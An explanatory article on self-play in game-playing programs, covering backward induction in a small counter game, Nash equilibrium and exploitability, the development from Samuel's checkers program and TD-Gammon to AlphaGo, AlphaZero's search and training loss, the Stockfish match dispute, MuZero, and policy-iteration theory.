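# Self-play: learning from game results when the best play is unknown, and training attackers and defenders against each other

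## What does it mean to learn a game from results alone?

Self-play trains a computer program by having it compete against itself and learn from the result of each contest. The opponent may be the current program, an earlier version of it, or a second learner that trains at the same time. The most famous results of self-play come from board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way and plays all three far above human level, although nobody knows the best moves in these games.

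Researchers now use the same idea on language models, the systems behind chatbots. An attacker model earns reward for making a defender model fail, and the defender earns reward for avoiding failure. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs or opponents that a person or program has chosen to make it fail.

### Experts, answer keys and final scores

A learning program needs some signal that separates good moves from bad ones. The programmer can get this signal from strong human players by collecting records of their games and training the program to predict the expert's move in each position. The program learns quickly because every move gets its own correction, but it learns to copy whatever the experts do, including their mistakes.

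*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives an example from backgammon. For about thirty years, nearly all experts played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, a risky play that leaves a lone checker where the opponent may well hit it. A program that copied their games would have learned to slot, but TD-Gammon, Tesauro's self-taught program, rated a different move higher. That evidence came from the program's own simulated games and could be doubted, but a few top players tried the new move in tournaments and did well. By 1995, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

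A program can also predict expert moves better than another program and still lose to it. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained one neural network to predict the moves in a database of human Go games and another of the same design through self-play only. The human-trained network started out stronger and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

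An answer key would be a better teacher than any expert, and some games have one. Computers have worked out the result of every chess ending with up to seven pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides, and a program could check its moves against those tables to find which ones throw away a win. In 2007 researchers solved checkers by finding a strategy for each side that secures at least a draw from the starting position, which did not require finding the right move for every position that could arise. No such answer key exists for chess or Go as a whole.

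The learner then has only the final result, which is determined by the rules and given as a single number, *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. It gets no score for individual moves. A lost game may contain fifty good moves and one terrible one, and the learner has to work out which was which, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. But the result is always correct, and only computer time limits the number of games.

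### Working backwards from the last counter

A small game illustrates how a best move can exist without anyone knowing it. Five counters lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

We can find the best play by working backward from the end. If no counters remain, the player to move has already lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move must leave one or two, so the opponent can win. The right move is therefore to take one counter when four are left and two when five are left, because either move leaves the opponent with three.

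| Counters left | Best move | Outcome for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −1 |
| 1 | take one | +1 |
| 2 | take two | +1 |
| 3 | either (both lose) | −1 |
| 4 | take one | +1 |
| 5 | take two | +1 |

If V(n) is the outcome with n counters left, then V(0) = −1, V(1) = +1, and for n ≥ 2, V(n) is the larger of −V(n−1) and −V(n−2). The minus signs appear because this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a position worth +1 to the opponent is worth −1 to the player who just moved.

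The same argument applies to any two-player zero-sum game in which both players see everything and every game must end. The rules fix the outcome of each finished position, and that outcome is its label. Once all the possible next positions from a given position have labels, that position is labelled with the best result the player to move can reach. Because no game runs forever, repeating this step eventually labels every position, including the starting one. In 1913, Ernst Zermelo proved for chess that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The argument also works for games with dice, such as backgammon, but there the label is an average over the possible rolls instead of a plain win or loss.

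Optimal play means getting the best result possible against a perfect opponent. The labels show that it exists, but finding it can still take a lot of computation.

### The size of chess and Go

The backward method has to visit positions, and chess has about 4.8 * 10^44 legal ones. Tromp estimated this number in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by drawing two million random arrangements of pieces and determining, with help from other programmers, whether a legal game could reach each one. A computer that labelled a trillion positions a second would need about 10^25 years to label them all.

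A Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white. A little over one percent of the possible arrangements are legal. Tromp (2016) calculated the exact number of legal arrangements, which is about 2.08 × 10^170.

The far larger numbers that people often quote usually count games instead of positions. Dean (2026) estimates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has roughly 10^360 possible games, because a game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each. The difference between counting games and counting positions caused a public quarrel in September 2026, which Gomez (2026) recounts in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X*. Musk predicted that computers would one day fully solve chess. Chess.com replied that possible chess games outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by about 40 orders of magnitude, and that solving chess would mean mapping all those games.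 Musk answered that legal positions are far fewer than atoms.

Musk had the better argument about what to count, because backward reasoning labels each position once, however many games pass through it. But 10^44 positions are still far too many to label one by one. Solving chess would require a proof that skips nearly all of them, as the checkers proof skipped many, and nobody has such a proof for chess.

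### Learning the counter game without the table

Suppose a learner has never seen the table above and is given only the results of games. Describing its situation requires two more terms. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible move in a position. The value of a position is the expected outcome from there, given how both sides will play.

Under that definition, a position's value depends on the policy the players follow. Suppose both players toss a coin to decide whether to take one counter or two, and take the last counter when only one is left. The same arithmetic as before, with averages in place of best moves, gives the player to move a value of +1 with one counter left, 0 with two, −1/2 with three, +1/4 with four and +1/8 with five. Five counters are therefore only slightly better than an even chance for the player to move, although they are worth +1 under optimal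 play.

Even so, the results of these clumsy games favor the correct first move, which is to take two counters. A first player who does this leaves three and wins 75% of the time, while taking one leaves four and wins only 37.5% of the time. A learner that tallied wins and losses over many games would find the correct first move, as well as the correct moves with four counters and with two.

A single game is much less useful. Suppose the first player makes a mistake by taking one, the second makes another by taking two, and the first then takes the last two and wins. The outcome of +1 gives the first player's opening mistake as much credit as the winning move. Only the average over many games shows the difference between the two moves.

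In a bigger game, even a move's average result can mislead, because a move that scores well against players who blunder may lose to one precise reply. So the learner has to improve the players and then collect new results from their games.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A trained policy can be measured by its record against past opponents. A harsher test is to play it against its best response, the strategy that scores highest against it.

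In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at the same moment, so neither can see the other's move and there is no order of play to reason backwards through. If one player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the other does best by always showing paper, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average of +1/4. Against a player who shows each sign a third of the time, every strategy averages 0. If both players mix in thirds, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is also the safest, since it guarantees the highest average that any strategy can guarantee.

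Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does against its best response than equilibrium play would. It is 1/4 for the player who favours rock and 1 for a player who always shows rock.

The counter game works the same way. When the coin-tosser moves first against an opponent who knows about the coin, half the time the coin-tosser takes one counter, leaving four, and is then certain to lose. The other half, the coin-tosser takes two, leaving three. The opponent's best move is then to take one, after which the coin-tosser wins only if the coin comes up "take two", which is an even chance. The coin-tosser therefore averages −1/2, while equilibrium play gets +1, so the exploitability is 1.5.

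A program can beat every opponent it has met and still be highly exploitable, if none of them played the best response to it. Nobody can compute the exact best response to a strong chess or Go program, so in practice people search for an opponent that exploits the program and measure how badly the program does against it. Learning to beat each opponent in turn doesn't guarantee progress either. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that only responds to its latest opponent may cycle through rock, paper and scissors indefinitely.

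### From checkers to AlphaGo

Programs were learning from self-play by the 1950s. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes a program that acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Both looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions they reached with a weighted sum of features, and worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would pick the reply that was worst for them. This is the counter-game method, stopped early and using estimated scores instead of known results. After each move, Alpha adjusted its weights to bring its earlier score closer to the one the look-ahead now gave. Beta kept its weights for the whole game. If Alpha came out ahead, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After several failures, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck. Game results decided which weights were kept but little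 else, because Samuel supplied the list of 38 features and fixed in advance that having more pieces is good. After 28 games the program was described as "a better-than-average player", though that description is imprecise and based on few games.

TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, relied far more on the outcome. It used a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, to predict the result from any backgammon position, and it played both sides by choosing the move with the best prediction. After every move, the training procedure moved the previous prediction towards the new one and applied a shrinking share of the correction to positions further back. At the end of the game, the real outcome *z* replaced the next prediction. The network began with random numbers, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. After 200,000 games,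 a version given only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had earlier trained on expert games using hand-made features. With those features added, TD-Gammon played better than every previous program. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Tesauro thought that the dice had helped by forcing the games into varied positions, and that chess and Go would need some substitute for them.

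AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, began by learning from human games. As Dean recounts, its policy network first learned to predict about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. On its own, that network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program. It then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game it was adjusted to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This raised its win rate against Pachi to 85%. Another 30 million self-play games taught a second network to predict the outcome from a position. In the match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method that explores promising moves more often and averages the values it finds. A year later, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without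 any human games. It started from random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

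## How does AlphaZero turn wins and losses into better moves?

AlphaGo's self-play training rewarded all of the winner's moves, good and bad. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero use the result only to train the network's forecast of who will win. That forecast guides a search, which chooses the moves, and training then pushes the network towards the moves the search favoured.

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. In December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) described AlphaZero more fully and reported new matches. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use nearly the same algorithm.

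### One network, two outputs

Everything AlphaZero learns about a game sits in one neural network, f, whose adjustable numbers (its weights) go by the letter θ. Given a position s, the network returns a pair:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the outcome z for the player about to move. In a game without draws, v = +0.4 means an estimated 70% chance that this player wins. Neither output involves looking ahead at future moves.

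AlphaZero's input is little more than a picture of the board, and it doesn't include how much each piece is worth. For Go, the input is 17 grids, each 19 by 19. Eight mark the player's own stones now and on the seven previous turns, eight do the same for the opponent, and one shows whose turn it is. The history matters because Go forbids certain repetitions. Chess needs 119 grids because it has six kinds of piece, and because castling rights and the draw rules depend on more than where the pieces stand. The chess output gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves. Nearly all of them are illegal in any given position, so the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest.

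AlphaGo had used separate networks for moves and values. To test combining them, Silver and colleagues trained both designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. The single network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and it raised playing strength by about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A newer layer design, taken from image recognition, added about 600 more.

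### How the search spends its visits

After AlphaGo Zero's longest training run, a player that simply chose the most probable move in p, without search, rated 3,055, not far below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The same network with search rated 5,185.

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move a from a position s, it keeps three numbers:

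- N(s,a), the number of times the search has gone through that move;
- Q(s,a), the average of the values it has found beyond the move;
- P(s,a), the probability the network gave the move at first sight, or its prior.

The tree grows by one position at a time, in a cycle that DeepMind's papers call a simulation. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

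where N(s) is the number of visits to s. When it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, called a leaf, it stops and runs the network once. The output p supplies the priors for the moves from that leaf, and v goes back up the path: every move along the way gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values found beyond it so far. The sign of v flips at each step up, as in the counter game. If the leaf is a finished game, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of v.

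In the score, Q favors moves that have turned out well, and the rest is a bonus for exploration. The bonus is larger for moves with a high prior, drops each time the search visits the move, and rises slowly while the search visits other moves. A move with a low prior is therefore tried later but still gets tried, and a move with a high prior loses its lead if its results are bad. The number c sets the weight of the bonus, and in AlphaZero it increases slightly as the search runs. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives settings under which c starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

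AlphaGo evaluated a leaf partly by a rollout, a fast game played from that position to the end with crude moves. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and used only v.

### Ten simulations by hand

Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it strongly favors A. The positions they lead to have values of −0.2, +0.4 and 0.0 for the player who is choosing. Let c be 1.5, let an unvisited move have Q = 0, and count the root itself as one visit, so that the bonus is not zero at the start. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that every visit to a move returns the same value. (In a real search each visit would usually go deeper and return a new one.)

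Before the first simulation, N(s) is 1 and each move's score is 1.5 times its prior, which gives 0.90 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C. The search tries A and gets a value of −0.2.

Now N(s) is 2. A's score is −0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √2 / 2, or 0.44. B, still unvisited, scores 1.5 × 0.3 × √2, or 0.64. The search goes to B and finds +0.4, which makes B more attractive still. The full run looks like this:

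| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited | Visits so far (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.26 | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.34 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.37 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.40 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
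| 8 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.42 | A | 3, 5, 0 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.45 | B | 3, 6, 0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.47 | B | 3, 7, 0 |

A and B tie exactly at the fourth simulation, and the table lists A because it has the higher prior. Choosing B instead would only swap the fourth and fifth visits.

The network favored A over B by two to one, but after ten simulations B has seven visits and A has three. A still gets an occasional visit despite its bad value because its high prior raises its bonus. C has no visits, but its score rises at every step, and it would get its first visit on the fifteenth simulation if the search continued. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games, which left plenty of time for a neglected move to be visited.

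### Choosing a move, and staying unpredictable

The search's recommendation, π, is each move's share of the visits, which is 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. Visit counts are a steadier guide than Q because a single lucky evaluation can give a move a high average, while a move with many visits has kept its score over repeated evaluations.

The program draws each move from a version of π in which a move's probability is proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, it plays A 30% of the time and B 70%. Lowering τ to 0.5 squares the visit counts, which raises B's share to 84%. With τ near zero, the program almost always plays the most visited move. In training, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each game to vary the games, then dropped it to nearly zero. After each move, it keeps the part of the tree below that move and continues the search from there.

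There is a second source of variety. Before each search in a training game, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root:

P(s,a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The numbers η(a) are random and add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the noise spreads across moves. DeepMind used α = 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. A low α puts most of the noise on a few moves. This is the aim in Go, because noise spread evenly over hundreds of moves would barely change any of them.

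Suppose the noise gives C a share of 0.8, and A and B 0.1 each. C's prior rises from 0.1 to 0.275, while A's falls to 0.475 and B's to 0.25. C now gets its first visit on the second simulation instead of the fifteenth. If C's value turned out to be high, the search would keep visiting it and π would shift towards it. Here its value is only 0.0, so B soon overtakes it in visits.

Temperature and noise give AlphaZero the variety that TD-Gammon got from the dice.

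### Attaching the result and computing the loss

The same network plays both sides until the game ends. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked hopeless to save computation, but resigning too early could record a loss in a game it could have won. To check for this, DeepMind played a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won. Chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length counted as draws.

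When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules and attaches the result, z, to every position. If White won, each position with White to move gets z = +1 and each position with Black to move gets z = −1, even those where White had just blundered and was likely to lose. The program stores each position s with the search's recommendation π and the outcome z.

Training draws random batches of these triples from recent games and adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

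loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The squared term measures the error in the network's forecast of the result. In the middle term, π · log p means multiplying each move's share of visits by the logarithm of the probability the network gave it, then adding up the products. The middle term is smallest when p matches π. The penalty, which in AlphaGo Zero was 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights, makes the network less likely to memorize particular games.

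Suppose the network's forecast for the three-move position is v = 0, which is also the average of the three leaf values weighted by the network's priors (0.6 × −0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0). The player to move went on to win, so z = +1.

- Forecast error: (1 − 0)² = 1.
- Policy error: −(0.3 × ln 0.6 + 0.7 × ln 0.3) = 0.15 + 0.84, or about 1.00. C contributes nothing, because its share of visits is zero.
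- Loss before the weight penalty: about 2.00.

One training step changes the weights slightly, in a direction that lowers this sum over the whole batch. For this position, that means raising v towards +1, raising the probability of B and lowering the other two. The forecast error could in principle fall to zero, but the policy error can't go below 0.61, its value when p equals π.

Suppose the player had lost instead. Then z = −1, and training pushes v down. The policy target is still 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so the policy error does not change. The loss lowers the forecasts for the positions the loser went through but, unlike in AlphaGo, does not directly make the loser's moves less likely. If positions after B keep ending in defeat, their values fall, and the next searches compute a lower Q for B and visit it less. Only then does π, and after it p, shift away from B. The updated network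 plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Both error terms could have equal weight because self-play kept producing new games. When Silver and colleagues trained the same network on human games for comparison, they cut the forecast term's weight to a hundredth so that the network would not fit those results too closely.

### What AlphaZero left out

To protect the quality of its training data, AlphaGo Zero tested its latest network every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best network so far. The latest network was used to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of those test games. AlphaZero doesn't use this test. It continually updates a single network and always uses the latest weights to play the next games.

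The second change was to include draws. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which was enough because its Go games could only end in a win or a loss. Many chess masters have believed that perfect play leads to a draw, so a program that accounted for only wins and losses would suit chess poorly. AlphaZero's v estimates the average outcome, with a draw counting as 0.

AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry of Go, whose rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. It trained on all eight versions of each position, which gave it eight times as much data, and it randomly rotated or reflected the board before each evaluation during search. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the kingside and queenside. AlphaZero used neither technique in any of its three games, including Go.

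DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings by automatic trial and error. AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the noise level and the schedule for reducing the size of the training steps. It also used the same network design for all three games, although that design suits Go much better than chess because it combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the AlphaZero that plays chess can't play Go.

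AlphaZero still relied on a few pieces of human knowledge. It used the rules to generate legal moves, work out the position after each move and score finished games. Its input was a grid that matched the shape of the board. DeepMind also supplied the typical number of legal moves, to scale the exploration noise, and a typical game length, to set the cut-off for long games.

### Training runs and match results

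AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After three hours it was grabbing stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It won their match 100–0 using four of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs), while the older version used 48.

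A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days, for 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The match doesn't show how much starting from human games mattered, though, because Master also kept AlphaGo's handmade features and rollouts.

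AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps in each game, with 4,096 positions per step. During training, 5,000 first-generation TPUs did nothing but play games, while a few dozen or fewer newer ones adjusted the network (64 in the 2017 preprint, 16 in the 2018 paper). In chess that came to 44 million games in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 a second. The main results from Silver and colleagues in 2018 were:

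| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| First milestone | passed Stockfish after 4 hours | passed Elmo after 2 hours | passed the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 30 hours |
| Match opponent | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
| Match result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

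In the Go match, AlphaZero played the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, not the much stronger 40-day version, so the result doesn't show that AlphaZero is the better Go player. It does show that the general method lost little or nothing by giving up the eightfold data. Repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the results did not depend on one lucky start. All of these matches measure AlphaZero's strength relative to another program, so they don't show how close it is to perfect play.

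### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The chess result that made headlines in December 2017 came from an earlier, smaller match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish was then a traditional chess program. Like Samuel's checkers program, it scored positions with a weighted sum of hand-designed features and worked backwards from those scores to choose a move. Its version of this method, alpha-beta search, skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

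Chess programmers objected to the match conditions almost at once. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers published a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who called the result "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it recognize critical moments and spend extra time on them, but that work was useless in a match that gave both programs exactly one minute per move. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran 64 threads, far more than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory (1 gigabyte) for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected that normal conditions would have produced many more draws. He also called the "four hours" of learning highly misleading, given the hardware behind it. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 chips, and the same computation would take one chip more than two years.

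The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) includes further criticism from Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. He pointed out that all engines run on the same processor in the main computer championship. He also complained that DeepMind had published ten chess games, all AlphaZero wins, although scientific papers usually show a system's weaknesses too. DeepMind declined to comment while the paper was under peer review.

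Some of the objections went too far. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. AlphaZero had used a huge bank of chips for training, but in the match it ran on one machine with four TPUs. Stockfish ran 64 threads, which few laptops can do. The preprint also reported 24 losses for AlphaZero, along with 290 wins and 886 draws, in 1,200 extra games that began from popular human openings.

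The 2018 paper addressed most of the complaints with a new match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide its time among moves as it chose. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish had the settings from its 2016 championship final: 44 threads on 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, and tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won by large margins against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a variant with a strong opening book (a prepared library of first moves). It won the games that started from the championship's openings too, and it still beat Stockfish overall when given a tenth of the thinking time.

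The rematch refuted the critics' suggestion, as chess24 described it, that Stockfish might still have won in fair conditions. But Romstad's own prediction was fairly accurate. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's overall score, counting draws as half a point, fell from 64% to about 57%. That reduced its lead on the Elo scale from 100 points to about 50.

The difference in hardware was the only complaint that no match could settle. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero was built for them, so Silver and colleagues ran each program on the kind of machine it was designed for. Romstad had called the contest a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and that was still true of the hardware.

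### MuZero: learning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize when a game has ended. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces all three uses with learned predictions. One part of its network turns the real board into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a candidate move and produces a new list, which represents the situation after the move. A third part predicts p and v from any such list. Training feeds five consecutive moves from a finished game through the network and corrects the predicted p and v at each step against the search's recommendations and the outcome. The numbers don't have to describe a legal board, as long as they lead to good predictions. The real game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result, but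 MuZero searched future positions without the rules. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. The same algorithm also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, which didn't fit AlphaZero's design because it assumed two players and one final result.

### What the strongest programs use in 2026

DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in a public tournament. In 2017, Romstad guessed that an open project with a large network of volunteers' computers might be able to reproduce it. Within weeks, such a project had started, called Leela Chess Zero and led at first by a Stockfish developer. It used AlphaZero's published method and won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading contest between chess programs, in 2019 and 2020.

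Stockfish then adopted part of the idea. In 2020 its developers replaced most of the handmade scoring with a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor, and by 2023 they had removed the rest. They kept the alpha-beta search, which worked well with the network despite a concern raised in the preprint. Neural networks make occasional large errors, and alpha-beta search passes the largest ones straight up to the root, while AlphaZero's averaging tends to cancel them out. That difference may well explain why AlphaZero's search worked, but Stockfish has still won every season of the championship since the middle of 2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* reports that it beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 in the final that ended in April 2026. In the previous final, in 2025, it beat Leela with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21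 losses.

Stockfish's network still depends indirectly on self-play. The release notes for Stockfish 19, which came out in September 2026, describe hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The strongest chess program therefore learns to judge positions largely from a descendant of AlphaZero, and it searches far faster than Leela can. The previous version could already examine more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

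Go programs have stayed closer to AlphaZero's design. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program of recent years, still uses Monte Carlo tree search and a network with two main outputs, trained on its own games. It also trains the network to predict some extra targets, such as which player will end up owning each point on the board.

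## Why does the loop improve without a teacher?

AlphaZero trains its network to copy the search, and the search takes its priors and values from that same network. The loop can still correct errors because looking ahead exposes some of the network's bad first guesses, and the rules determine the result of every finished game.

The loop is a version of policy iteration, a method from around 1960 that repeats two steps. Evaluation works out the value of each position when play follows the current policy. Improvement then changes the policy to pick the move with the best value in each position. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as doing the same. Its search improves the policy, the results of games played with the search evaluate that policy, and the network is trained on both.

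### Policy iteration in the counter game

The five-counter game is small enough to run policy iteration exactly. The starting policy, "always take one", is poor. If both players follow it, the player to move wins with an odd number of counters and loses with an even number. The improvement step looks one move ahead and picks the move with the better value, keeping the old move in a tie. Both players then adopt the new policy and the next round begins.

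| Counters left | Starting policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one | two | two | two | two |
| 3 | one | one | one | one | either |
| 4 | one | two | one | one | one |
| 5 | one | one | one | two | two |

Three rounds are enough, and a fourth changes nothing. But round 1 replaced the starting policy's correct move with four counters with a losing one. This happened because the old values assumed that an opponent left with two counters would take only one, while the same round changed that reply to taking both.

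When only one player is learning, choosing the best move by the current policy's true values never lowers the value of any position. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out this result, called the policy improvement theorem. With finitely many positions and moves, exact policy iteration then reaches an optimal policy in a finite number of rounds. The proof no longer holds when both players change at once, and *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) cites examples from 1978 and 1990 in which the simple method never settles.

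Games that must end don't have this problem. Play becomes correct first in the positions closest to the end and stays correct there, and each round extends correct play at least one step further back. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same backward argument to prove that a softened form of policy iteration converges in games of finite length. In its test on a seven-position counting game, the moves near the end became correct first.

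### Expert iteration

Nobody can evaluate every position in chess or Go, so AlphaZero searches only the positions that come up in its games and relies on the network to generalize to similar ones. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) developed the same loop independently of DeepMind and called it expert iteration. It pairs a fast network, called the apprentice, with a slow tree search, called the expert. In each round, the apprentice plays itself to generate positions, the expert searches them, and a new apprentice trains on the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the next expert's search. In each round, the new apprentice can improve by no more than the gap between the old apprentice and the expert, and it improves less if it copies the expert badly.

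Anthony and colleagues tested both halves of the loop in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their first expert was a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no network. After training on about 400,000 of its moves, an apprentice that didn't look ahead won 87 of 162 games against it. They then used an apprentice to guide the search, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. The apprentice's guidance helped far more than doubling the plain search's simulations, which had produced a win rate of only 56%.

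The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran the same number of simulations, and 59% when MoHex ran ten times as many. Expert iteration also learned faster than AlphaGo's method, which made winners' moves more likely. Anthony and colleagues attribute expert iteration's steady progress to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so avoids plans that work only against the current opponent. In the counter game, looking two moves ahead would have prevented the mistake with four counters.

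### What approximation breaks

The exact proofs need correct values, and a network's values are only estimates. Suppose that every evaluation is wrong by at most δ. The standard guarantee for a single player, as *Approximate dynamic programming with (min,+) linear function approximation for Markov decision processes* (2014) gives it, is that the policy eventually falls short of the optimum by at most

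2δα / (1 − α)²

where α is a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay. With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.99, the bound is 198. Outcomes run from −1 to +1, so no policy can fall short by more than 2, and the guarantee is empty. Board games normally use α = 1, for which the formula has no finite value.

Approximate policy iteration can also alternate between policies forever. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) gives a small example with two policies, one that goes left and one that goes right. The best-fitting value estimate for each policy makes the other direction look better, so the program keeps switching. In another example, the program settles on the worse policy.

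Changing the policy in smaller steps helps the loop improve. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares the standard method with a conservative one that mixes a little of each new policy into the old. The conservative method's guarantee can be arbitrarily better, but the method may need far more rounds. AlphaZero limits its policy changes in a similar way. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the share of search visits AlphaZero gives each move approximates the solution to a trade-off between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the network's priors.

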